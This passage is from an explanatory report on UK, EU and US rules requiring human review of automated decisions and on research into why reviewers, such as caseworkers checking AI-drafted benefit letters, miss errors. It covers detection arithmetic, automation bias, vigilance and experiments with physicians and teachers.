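These criteria apply to every decision about a person, and the organisation should keep a record of how the human was involved. Spot checks are not sufficient, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. Sampling repetitive work, as Oregon suggests, would therefore fail these criteria if the work consisted of significant decisions. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement either. The ICO does accept that a human is involved when an HR manager reviews the data from an automatic clocking-in system and then decides to warn an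 employee about lateness.

The draft is more demanding than many organisations may realise. The ICO found that many employers using automated recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions, according to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

The guidance is still a draft, according to the ICO's overview, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and *AI and recruitment*, a briefing by the law firm Edwin Coe, expected a final version later in the year. A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions is to follow.

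### Colorado, California and US federal agencies

The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions, so the rules depend on the state and on who makes the decision. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which the law blog Byte Back (2026) calls the first comprehensive state law of its kind, would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care. Before it took effect, the state replaced it in May 2026 with Senate Bill 26-189, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) explains that the new law shifts from broad governance duties and impact assessments to notices, explanations, data correction and human review.

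The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and insurance. It defines meaningful human review with unusual precision. The reviewer must have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and the training to conduct the review. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, so reading only the machine's summary of an application is not enough. Finally, the reviewer must not "default to the system output" and needs enough information to understand the output's purpose, limitations and main factors.

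The rule is precise, but the right it grants is narrow. A company owes this review only after an adverse outcome, only if the person asks for it, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and nobody has to check a refusal before it takes effect.

Colorado's Department of Law adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that what is reasonable depends partly on the potential harm, the cost and the availability of qualified staff, and that a company that declines a review must justify this with specific evidence. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the October draft presumed review was reasonable after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need such as shelter, and gave companies 45 days to complete it. The draft also protected reviewers from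 retaliation, which matters because a reviewer who fears for her job cannot freely use her authority.

Human approval does not take a tool outside Colorado's law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Colorado ADMT Comments* (2026) had asked for rules that would make the reviewer's practical ability to override the output decisive, however rarely anyone used it. The adopted rules are stricter. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) explains that an output may materially influence a decision simply because the decision-maker reviews it. The firm gives the example of a manager who interviews mainly the candidates that a tool ranked highest. The law does exclude tools that an individual uses solely to summarise, translate, draft or present information for human review.

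Enforcement of Colorado's law may be slow. Only the attorney general can bring a case, normally after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first fiscal year, based on 0.4 of an additional full-time post. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, is challenging the law in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to file a motion for an injunction, and that the attorney general can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that motion.

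California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, says the two have "vastly different thresholds". California regulates technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A tool is exempt if the human reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Where the rules apply, a business must give notice before using the tool, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

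A Californian business can therefore avoid these duties by having real reviewers, which also gives it a reason to exaggerate how thorough its reviewers are. In Colorado, the same business would owe the notice whether or not it had real reviewers.

Federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. Agencies must test these systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators and ensure human oversight. People affected should have access to human review and a way to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt these practices. After that date, an agency should stop any high-impact use that falls short unless its chief AI officer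 has granted a waiver. The memorandum is executive policy, so a later one can replace it without legislation, just as M-25-21 replaced a 2024 memorandum.

### A caseworker with thirty seconds

Suppose the benefits office now has the model read each application, propose an outcome and draft the letter. The caseworker can change anything, but she approves each refusal in thirty seconds without opening the file. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, she can read 120 words in that time, which may be less than the whole letter.

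| Regime | Does it cover the office? | Are thirty seconds enough? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, if it is in the EU, from 2 December 2027 | Doubtful. She has authority but little chance to interpret the output, and arguably not the necessary support |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | No, because the letters are not published | Not relevant |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if it is in the EU | Probably not. The refusal is then unlawful unless an exception applies |
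| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Yes, if it is in the UK | No, under the ICO's draft. The refusal can still be lawful with the safeguards |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | No, but a private landlord would be covered | Not as the review that a rejected tenant can request. No prior check is required |
| California's rules | No, but many large landlords would be covered | No. The landlord would owe notice and, usually, an opt-out |
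| OMB M-25-21 | Only if it were a federal agency | Doubtful, though the memorandum sets no minimum time |

Colorado's row reflects the Department of Law's statement, in the cover letter to its October draft, that the law does not apply to state and local governments, even though public benefits are among the areas the law covers. The department encouraged those governments to comply voluntarily.

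Most of these answers would change if the caseworker had read the file and decided to refuse before the model wrote anything, and had spent the thirty seconds only checking the wording. That would count as meaningful human involvement in the UK, and the AI Act's exemption and Colorado's exclusion for drafting tools would probably apply too. Review time alone doesn't show which situation occurred, so the office needs a record of when she opened the file and what she decided.

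The letter could still be wrong. If the model gives an appeal deadline of 14 days instead of 28, the woman may lose her right to appeal even though the decision-maker has satisfied the rules on human involvement. These rules mostly concern who took the decision, and largely leave the letter's accuracy to other law, such as the rules on what a valid refusal must contain.

A British office could also admit that its refusals are solely automated, drop the thirty-second approval and offer the safeguards, an option that an EU office may not have. The woman would then at least know that no person had considered her case and that she could ask for someone to do so, but she would still have to find the error herself. For people who are ill, or who have trouble reading official letters, a real check before the decision helps much more than a right to object afterwards.

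### Do the rules assume too much of people?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, thinks rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that a person be able to override the algorithm, and some require meaningful human input.

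His first objection is empirical. The policies rely on people being able to judge when an algorithm is wrong, but in the studies he reviews, people often defer to bad advice and override good advice. Explaining the output to them does not reliably help.

The second objection follows from the first. If people can't perform the oversight, a rule that requires it makes a flawed tool look acceptable without making it safer. Suppose the benefits office buys a system that wrongly refuses applicants with foreign surnames more often than others. Campaigners object, and the office answers that a caseworker approves every refusal, as the law requires. The system stays as it is, and when the errors are discovered, the caseworker takes the blame instead of the managers who bought the system.

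Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency would need approval to go ahead.

His evidence comes largely from tools that produce scores and predictions. A risk score of 7 out of 10 gives a reviewer little to check, whereas a drafted refusal cites rules and facts she can look up if she has time. The first objection may therefore be weaker for generated text, at least for errors visible in the letter, but it applies fully to the surname problem.

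Better tools may not solve the problem either, because people may check a reliable system less carefully. Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions automation bias, so *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes too far in claiming that the article does not acknowledge such issues. The post is more convincing when it says that the article does not seriously address them, because people who are told about a bias may still be unable to resist it.

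These laws include safeguards other than human oversight, which is one reply to Green. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, govern their data and achieve appropriate accuracy, so an office could not legally rely on its caseworker to excuse a badly built tool. This reply is accurate for the Act as written, but it is weaker for the many generative uses outside the high-risk class, where a promise of human review may be the main safeguard an office can cite.

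Others accept much of the criticism and propose repairing the rules through technical standards. Providers that follow the EU's harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the Act. If those standards referred to current research on automation bias and on how people work with AI, "remain aware" could become partly testable. For instance, a provider might have to test its approval screen on real caseworkers and change the design if they accepted wrong drafts. The standards would have to cover deployers too, because the bias also comes from workload and office pressure, which providers don't control. The postponement to December 2027 leaves some time for this.

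*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes that traditional ways of testing compliance can't easily handle a requirement that oversight be effective. A checklist is cheap, but a caseworker who spends thirty seconds on each case could pass it because she is trained, has the authority to reject the AI's output, and has a "reject" button. An experiment with known errors would quickly show that she misses them, but it costs more, and its result may not hold after the office changes the model or doubles her workload. Standards that only cite the research would probably become another checklist.

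Defenders of the rules can also cite the right to be heard, which Green's evidence about detection does not undermine. But that right supports a review in which somebody listens to the woman, like the one Colorado offers on request, rather than a thirty-second approval.

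## Why reviewers miss errors: the arithmetic and the psychology

A caseworker can have all the training, authority and access that the law requires and still approve wrong letters. The number of wrong letters she approves depends on how often the drafts are wrong and how often she notices.

### How many errors escape

Suppose a share p of draft letters are wrong before review, and the reviewer catches and corrects a share d of those, which is her detection rate. The share of all letters that go out wrong is then p(1 − d).

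Suppose the benefits office sends 10,000 AI-drafted letters a month, 3% of the drafts are wrong and the caseworkers catch 40% of the wrong ones. They correct 120 of the 300 wrong drafts, and 180 reach residents. The supplier then improves the model, and the share of wrong drafts falls to 1%. Because the caseworkers now seldom find errors, they read less closely and catch only 20% of the wrong drafts. They correct 20 of the 100, and 80 reach residents.

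Residents are better off, although the review has become much worse. Even if the office stopped reviewing, the new model's errors would put only 100 wrong letters in the mail, fewer than before. If the error rate had fallen only to 2.5% while detection halved, 200 wrong letters would have gone out, more than before. A new error rate below the old escape rate of 1.8% guarantees an improvement, however inattentive the reviewers become. Above 1.8%, the result depends on how far their attention falls.

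Corrections fall from 120 a month to 20, which looks like a sixfold improvement in the model, but its errors fell only threefold.

Volume also matters, because a lower error rate can still mean more wrong letters. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors are costly, describes a hypothetical review agency that receives three times as many applications because AI helps people develop them. Better screening halves the agency's error rate, yet harmful approvals rise by half. Similarly, if the benefits office sent 30,000 letters with an error rate of 1.5% and reviewers still caught 40% of the wrong ones, they would miss 270 instead of 180.

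The formula leaves out the errors that reviewers introduce. If a caseworker spoils one correct draft in 200, perhaps by changing a new income limit back to the old one she remembers, she adds about 48 errors a month in the original example, offsetting 40% of the errors she corrects.

### When a check pays for itself

Let L be the average loss the office avoids by catching a wrong letter, and c the cost of checking one letter. Checking every letter saves money only if p × d × L is greater than c. Suppose L is £200 and c is £1, the cost of three minutes' work at £20 an hour.

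| | Original model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts (p) | 300 (3%) | 100 (1%) |
| Errors caught (d) | 120 (40%) | 20 (20%) |
| Errors that escape | 180 | 80 |
| Loss avoided per check (p × d × L) | £2.40 | £0.40 |
| Cost of each error caught | £83 | £500 |

Checking every letter saves more than it costs with the original model, but not with the improved one. The office can still save money by checking only the letters most likely to contain errors. Suppose that 60 of the improved model's 100 wrong drafts are among 2,000 letters that state or change an entitlement. The error rate in that group is 3%, so each check avoids £1.20 of loss on average, which is more than it costs. Among the other 8,000 letters, each check avoids only £0.20.

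More careful checking can also cost more than it saves. If a caseworker spent half an hour on each draft and caught 90% of the original model's errors, each check would cost £10 and prevent an average of £5.40 in losses. The office would do better to save such checks for letters where a mistake costs more than about £370, such as a refusal of housing support.

The answer also depends on whose losses the office counts. No check in the table is worth its cost if the office counts only the £15 it spends on issuing a corrected letter, but many are if it also counts the rent a family couldn't pay. The test covers only the detection of errors, so it leaves out the value of hearing the woman's explanation about her son.

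### A second reviewer

Two reviewers who each catch 40% of errors will together catch 64% only if the second is as likely to catch an error the first missed as any other error. In that case, if there are 300 errors, the first reviewer misses 180 and the second catches 72 of those, so 108 escape.

Suppose instead that half of the 300 errors are visible in the letter itself, such as two different deadlines, and the other half appear only when someone opens the file. Neither reviewer opens it, so each catches 80% of the visible errors and none of the hidden ones, which is still 40% overall. The first reviewer catches 120, leaving 30 visible errors, and the second catches 24 of those, so 156 errors are missed. The second reviewer costs another £10,000 a month and avoids £4,800 of loss, compared with £14,400 if the two had missed different errors. The office would gain more by giving the second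 person a different task, such as reading the file first and writing down the correct outcome before seeing the draft.

### What a sample can show

To estimate p or the escape rate, the office has to check some letters more reliably than its ordinary review does. Suppose it checks 299 letters picked at random and finds no errors. If 1% of all letters were wrong, the chance of this result would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. The office can therefore claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of letters are wrong. If it had found even one error, it couldn't make that claim. To allow for one error, it would have to plan from the start to check 473 letters.

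If a senior caseworker checks fifty sent letters at the end of the month and all of them are correct, she can still only rule out an error rate above about 6%.

The calculation also assumes that whoever checks the sample finds every error in it. If the checker catches only 40%, like an ordinary reviewer, a true error rate of 1% looks like 0.4%. The office then needs about 750 apparently clean letters to make the same claim, and it can work out that number only if it knows the checker's detection rate. The sample therefore needs slower and better-informed checking than the letters had the first time.

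The office can measure d with a seeded error test, slipping known errors into the reviewers' normal work and counting how many they catch. If they catch 20 out of 50, the best estimate is 40%, but with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 54%. With 300 wrong drafts a month, reviewers would then miss between 138 and 216 of them. Seeding 500 errors would narrow the range to about 36% to 44%, but a larger sample would not correct for seeded errors that are easier to spot than real ones.

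### Long watches and rare errors

In the 1940s, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study how well people keep watch. He had participants watch a simulated radar display for two hours, looking for occasional signals. Their accuracy dropped by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly.

Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites Mackworth for the stronger claim that it is "impossible" for even a highly motivated person to keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. A 10% drop hardly justifies that word, but the decline itself is well established. It applies most directly to supervision, where the officer watches automatic replies go out and usually does nothing. It applies less directly to a caseworker who approves each letter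 and so has something to do every few minutes. Bainbridge also says that operators notice odd readings on the instruments they use for their own work, though they may be poor at noticing changes elsewhere.

For people who approve outputs one by one, the rarity of errors is probably the bigger problem. Psychologists study the effect of rarity with visual search tasks, in which people look for a target among other objects and say whether it is there. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the basic result, by Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, and 30% when they appeared in 1% of the images.

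The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible to it, and that drivers overlook road hazards more often when hazards are rare. Real targets can also be rarer than those in most experiments. In cancer screening and baggage checks, they appear in well under 1% of cases, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

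When errors are rare, people may demand more evidence before they call something wrong. Someone who approved every draft from the improved model would be right 99% of the time, so each doubtful case looks more likely to be a false alarm. Caruso and colleagues analyse the effect as a shift in the person's criterion, meaning the amount of evidence they require. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, put more weight on attention. They compared 60 participants' searches for targets that appeared 10% and 50% of the time, and attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Both explanations could be true of the same caseworker. Telling her to be more suspicious might correct her criterion, but it won't help with a paragraph her eyes passed over while her mind wandered.

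Simple remedies for missing rare targets have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only one helped people detect more rare targets. It gave them bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer, but it also increased false alarms.

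These percentages don't transfer to checking letters. A searcher knows what the target looks like and sees the whole image at once, whereas a caseworker may not know what kind of error to look for and may have to open another document to find it. In *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, Breeden (2025) nevertheless applies the vigilance decrement and the rarity effect to people who monitor generative AI in finance, and calls reliance on human-in-the-loop control a great fallacy. Breeden, who heads an analytics firm, proposes that software screen the outputs first. His evidence comes from tasks such as screening at airports and inspecting nuclear weapons parts, not from people reading generated text, so it makes his conclusion plausible but doesn't establish it.

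If the rarity effect holds for letters, a better model makes each remaining error more expensive to find. In the office's example, the cost rose from £83 to £500. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon showing that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate. *Flow-by-Flow* adds that even motivated supervisors can handle only a limited amount of work.

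### Trusting a machine that is usually right

Rare errors would be hard to find even if a person had written the drafts, and trust in the machine makes them harder to find. Complacency means monitoring a system less closely than one should because it normally works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments and concludes that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. The review found it in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it.

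The caseworker's other duties are therefore part of the problem. If she has residents on the phone and her own cases to finish, the drafts are the one task that seems to get done without her. Neglecting them is reasonable on most days, since the calls have to be answered and the drafts are nearly always right. Automation bias has a related cause, but it can also affect someone who does read the draft. She sees the wrong income limit and accepts it because the system supplied it.

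Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had described the underlying difficulty decades earlier. In power stations, chemical plants and aircraft, she wrote, designers automated what they could because they thought operators unreliable. The operators kept the tasks that designers couldn't automate, and also had to monitor the automation. Bainbridge saw an irony in asking operators to check a computer installed to do the job better than they could. She called this an "impossible task", and asked on what basis a human could decide which of the computer's decisions to accept if human judgement wasn't good enough to make them.

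Checking the machine's work is more feasible in a benefits office. The office uses a language model mainly for speed, and an experienced caseworker often knows the rules better than the model does. A letter, unlike a reactor, can also wait while she looks something up. But other parts of Bainbridge's argument fit well. Plant operators used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, which they needed to make good decisions. A caseworker who writes a letter herself builds a similar picture as she reads the file. If she only reviews the draft, she starts without that picture, and three minutes may not be enough to build it.

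Checking can also cancel the time saved. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. A caseworker who works out the entitlement before reading the AI's draft does much the same. She reviews the draft well, but she has already done most of the work it was meant to save.

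Keeping a record does not guarantee attention either. Plants made operators write down instrument readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers can tick a box marked "checked against file" just as inattentively. Bainbridge also thought it a mistake to create artificial computer failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the system. Her objection applies to seeded errors if they are frequent or if staff mistake them for the model's own. Hiding fifty errors among 10,000 letters and explaining them to staff afterwards should do little harm.

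Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which need a person least often, may require the most training for that person, because skills fade without use and the person gets almost no practice at dealing with failures.

### Fluent text and missing sentences

Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but language models often fail without visible signs. A rushed colleague's draft may have a half-finished sentence or last year's letterhead, and reviewers learn to read such drafts more carefully. A model's wrong paragraphs are as tidy as its correct ones, so reviewers can't tell from their appearance which ones need closer reading.

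*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined this with AI coding agents. In a first study of 12 people, users accepted plausible outputs without evaluating them thoroughly and recognised the lapse only in retrospect. In a second, controlled study, 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes gave correct output, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced a silent defect, meaning code that looked fine but was wrong. The researchers tracked participants' gaze and actions and asked for their own assessments. Many participants were highly confident while they missed silent defects. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the fault, and others misread evidence of the defect that was in front of them.

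A caseworker who carefully checks a letter's name, spelling and tone may feel she has checked the letter, even though none of those checks would reveal a wrong reporting deadline. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. When the screen for reviewing an agent's work was redesigned to spell out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. An office therefore learns little about reviewers' accuracy by asking how sure they are.

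Omissions are even harder to catch. The caseworker can check a false deadline against the rule, but when a sentence is missing, nothing in the letter prompts her to check. Fluent writing also makes omissions harder to notice, because a letter that reads smoothly from greeting to signature feels complete.

A single detection rate can hide this. Suppose 200 of the 300 wrong drafts contain a false statement and 100 leave something out, and reviewers catch 55% of the false statements and 10% of the omissions. They catch 120 errors, again 40%, but miss 90 of each kind. Omissions therefore make up a third of the errors in the drafts and half of those that reach residents. If the office had seeded only false statements, which are easier to invent, it would have measured a detection rate of 55% and expected reviewers to miss 135 errors instead of 180.

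### Who takes the blame

When one of those letters does harm, the caseworker's name is on it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) compares a person in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person has limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

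At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline attributed the accident mainly to human error. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made it worse, but she objects that this account leaves out the control room's designers and the managers who had ignored a recurring fault in the filters.

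The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, shows how formal rules can produce the same result. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled a recoverable stall. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. Under the certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be at fault. An office that treats its system as safe because a caseworker approves every letter has adopted a similar rule.

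Elish also gives a counterexample, in which the manufacturer took the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had months to find the software fault before the public heard of it. By this reasoning, reviewers of text are highly exposed to blame. Anyone can read the wrong income limit in the letter, so it seems obvious afterwards that the caseworker should have caught it.

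Her cases are famous accidents chosen to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often blame is misplaced. She also writes about public perceptions of fault, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. The arithmetic gives her argument some support. If managers allow three minutes a letter and know that reviewers catch 40% of errors at that pace, they can predict 180 wrong letters a month, whoever signs them. That is a reason to hold someone responsible for the whole process, as the officials quoted in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* recommend. It does not excuse a caseworker who had the file and enough time to check the letter but chose not to.

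### Two numbers that theory cannot supply

The psychology suggests that d falls as p falls, but not by how much, and the formula works with any values. An office can't recover them from its own records of corrections either, because those show only p × d. The 120 corrections a month are consistent with very different situations:

| Share of drafts that are wrong (p) | Detection rate (d) | Corrections | Escaped errors |
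|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 100% | 120 | 0 |
| 3% | 40% | 120 | 180 |
| 6% | 20% | 120 | 480 |

Researchers who model human review have to assume detection and correction rates. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the use of AI to flag errors in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. It assumes that the AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that human reviewers correct 80% of the real errors flagged, so 64% of detectable errors would be fixed. When the researchers lowered the human correction rate to 60%, 17 jurisdictions reached the target if staff relied on the AI's flags alone, and 24 did if staff combined the flags with ordinary review. When they lowered the AI's detection rate to 60% instead, the figures were 17 and 25. Testing different rates shows how much the results depend on them, but it doesn't establish which rates are correct.

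Experiments can measure d for a particular task. Organisations can also measure their own, but few seem to. WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls* reports a survey in which only one bank in five used tools to formally monitor how well human review of generative AI works. Four of the six largest, globally important banks that answered did so, using measures such as hit rates, escalations and error detection.

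## Experiments on whether people catch wrong AI output

Researchers measure detection rates much as an office would with a seeded error test, but they do it outside people's normal work and usually write the cases themselves. If they choose at random who receives the wrong answers, a large difference between the groups is probably due to the errors rather than to who was in each group.

Some of these experiments use generated text, such as a drafted message or a suggested diagnosis with reasons, and others use predictions, such as a score, a category or a recommendation. Results for predictions may not hold for text, because a caseworker can look up the rule that a letter cites, but someone who reviews a score mostly has to judge the case again.

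### Doctors who review generated text

The experiment most like the benefits office's work involved replies to patients. Biro and colleagues (2025) recruited 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area, as Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. Each physician received 18 messages of the kind patients send through a clinic's website, with an AI-drafted reply to each, and could edit the draft before "sending" it. Four drafts contained a significant error:

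- One had a typing error in the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One gave general advice about stomach viruses when the child's symptoms pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four. *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a PcMED Project summary on a medical education site, reports that they missed about two thirds of the wrong drafts on average. Their detection rate of about a third is slightly below the 40% assumed for the benefits office. At that rate, the caseworkers would correct about 100 of 300 wrong drafts a month and let 200 through.

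Seven to nine physicians sent each wrong draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four edited the draft without correcting the error. An office that counted edits would record those four as active reviewers. In a survey after the task, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

The experiment can't show whether omissions are harder to catch than errors visible on the screen, because it included only one or two of each kind. Only five physicians flagged the missed diabetes, an omission, but at least 13 failed to catch the visible errors, a typing error and outdated guidance.

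The experiment shows that review let most of these errors through, which is the finding that matters to an organisation relying on review. It does not show that the drafts made the replies worse, because no group wrote replies without AI. A physician who had not kept up with the vaccination guidance might have given the same outdated advice unaided.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), a preprint, reports a trial in Pakistan that did include a comparison group. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual sources. For 22 of them, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three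 of the cases. The other 22 received unmodified suggestions.

Three physicians, who did not know which participants had seen the errors, then graded each answer's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the proposed next steps. The group with unmodified suggestions averaged 84.9%, and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

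A wrong suggestion may lower a physician's score on a case by more than 14 points. If the score averages all six cases and the loss came entirely from the three with planted errors, it averaged about 28 points on those three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that consulting ChatGPT was optional and only about 70% of participants did so, so some physicians may never have seen an error.

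However, the experiment compared good advice with bad advice, and no physicians worked without advice. The 14-point loss therefore combines the effect of being misled with the effect of going without useful help. For example, a physician might have misdiagnosed a case alone but got it right with good advice. If she received bad advice and misdiagnosed it, she would add to the loss even though the AI did not lead her away from anything she knew. The preprint attributes the loss to automation bias, but separating the two effects would have required a third group without ChatGPT.

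Lack of time doesn't obviously explain the loss, since the physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, about four times what the caseworker has for a letter. They also knew of the risk. Because every participant had the training, the trial can't show whether the training reduced the loss, only that a considerable loss remained. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, have since tested whether warning signals reduce the same problem.

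### The same wrong grade from a colleague or a machine

People also miss mistakes made by other people. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether people are more lenient with a machine's mistakes by keeping the mistake the same and changing only who had supposedly made it. The study did not use an AI system. Each of the 1,339 participants, all teachers in Greece, saw a pupil's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some that a colleague had given the mark and others that an algorithm had.

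The mark was always 5, which was wrong in both versions. A list under the exercise showed which of its five answers were correct. In the harsh version, four were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the 5 would be three points away in either version.

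| Version | Fair mark | Average distance, colleague's mark | Average distance, algorithm's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (5 is too low) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Lenient (5 is too high) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

In the harsh version, the raw difference between the two labels was 0.20 points, or about 14%. Adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subject and county raised it to 0.30 points, which is the 22% that the researchers report. In the lenient version, the difference was slightly in the other direction and could easily be due to chance.

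The effect of the label was small compared with the errors that teachers left uncorrected under both labels. The right answers were marked for them, but even when they thought a colleague had given the grade, they left almost half of the original error in the harsh version and almost two thirds in the lenient one. Some teachers may have disagreed that each answer was worth exactly two points, but the effect of the label persisted when the researchers moved the fair mark up or down by one.

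#### Why lenient errors showed no such effect

The researchers think teachers take strictness as a sign of competence. Megalokonomou explains in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people do not give a lenient system the same benefit of the doubt. After grading, the teachers rated the source of the original mark on ability, intentions, fairness, responsibility and whether they understood its reasoning. In the harsh version, perceived ability statistically accounted for about 73% of the label's effect and responsibility for about 47%, but these shares overlap and can't be added together. In the lenient version, teachers rated the algorithm below the colleague on all five qualities. This distrust made them more willing to correct its mark and seems to have cancelled out any deference.

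That explanation is plausible but uncertain. The teachers answered these questions after choosing a mark, so some may have adjusted their opinion of the source to justify the mark. The paper's claims about ability are also hard to reconcile. It reports that teachers considered the human more able than the AI in both versions, by a smaller margin in the harsh one, but its statistical explanation only works if the AI label raised perceived ability in the harsh version.

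Teachers may dislike lowering a pupil's mark to 2, whoever proposed the 5. This would explain why they corrected the lenient error less under both labels, and it would leave little room for the label to have an effect. The estimate for the lenient version is also imprecise, with a confidence interval (−0.63 to 0.41) that includes an effect as large as the one in the harsh version. A separate test found a significant difference between the two versions, so the asymmetry is probably real, but this doesn't show that people are immune to lenient AI errors.

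Teachers who were under 51, held a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology deferred noticeably to the harsh algorithm. Estimated deference was close to zero among those who were older, less qualified or less confident, though the differences between the groups are uncertain. Even so, the results give no reason to assume that an office's keenest AI users will be its best reviewers.

Wrongly refusing someone the housing allowance is like giving the harsh mark, and wrongly awarding it is like giving the lenient one. If the asymmetry found in grading also applies to benefits, caseworkers would be more willing to let an unjust refusal stand when it came from the machine than when it came from a colleague. The experiment is a reason to test for this separately, by planting wrong refusals as well as wrong awards among the cases they review.

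### Recruiters and lenders with a biased adviser

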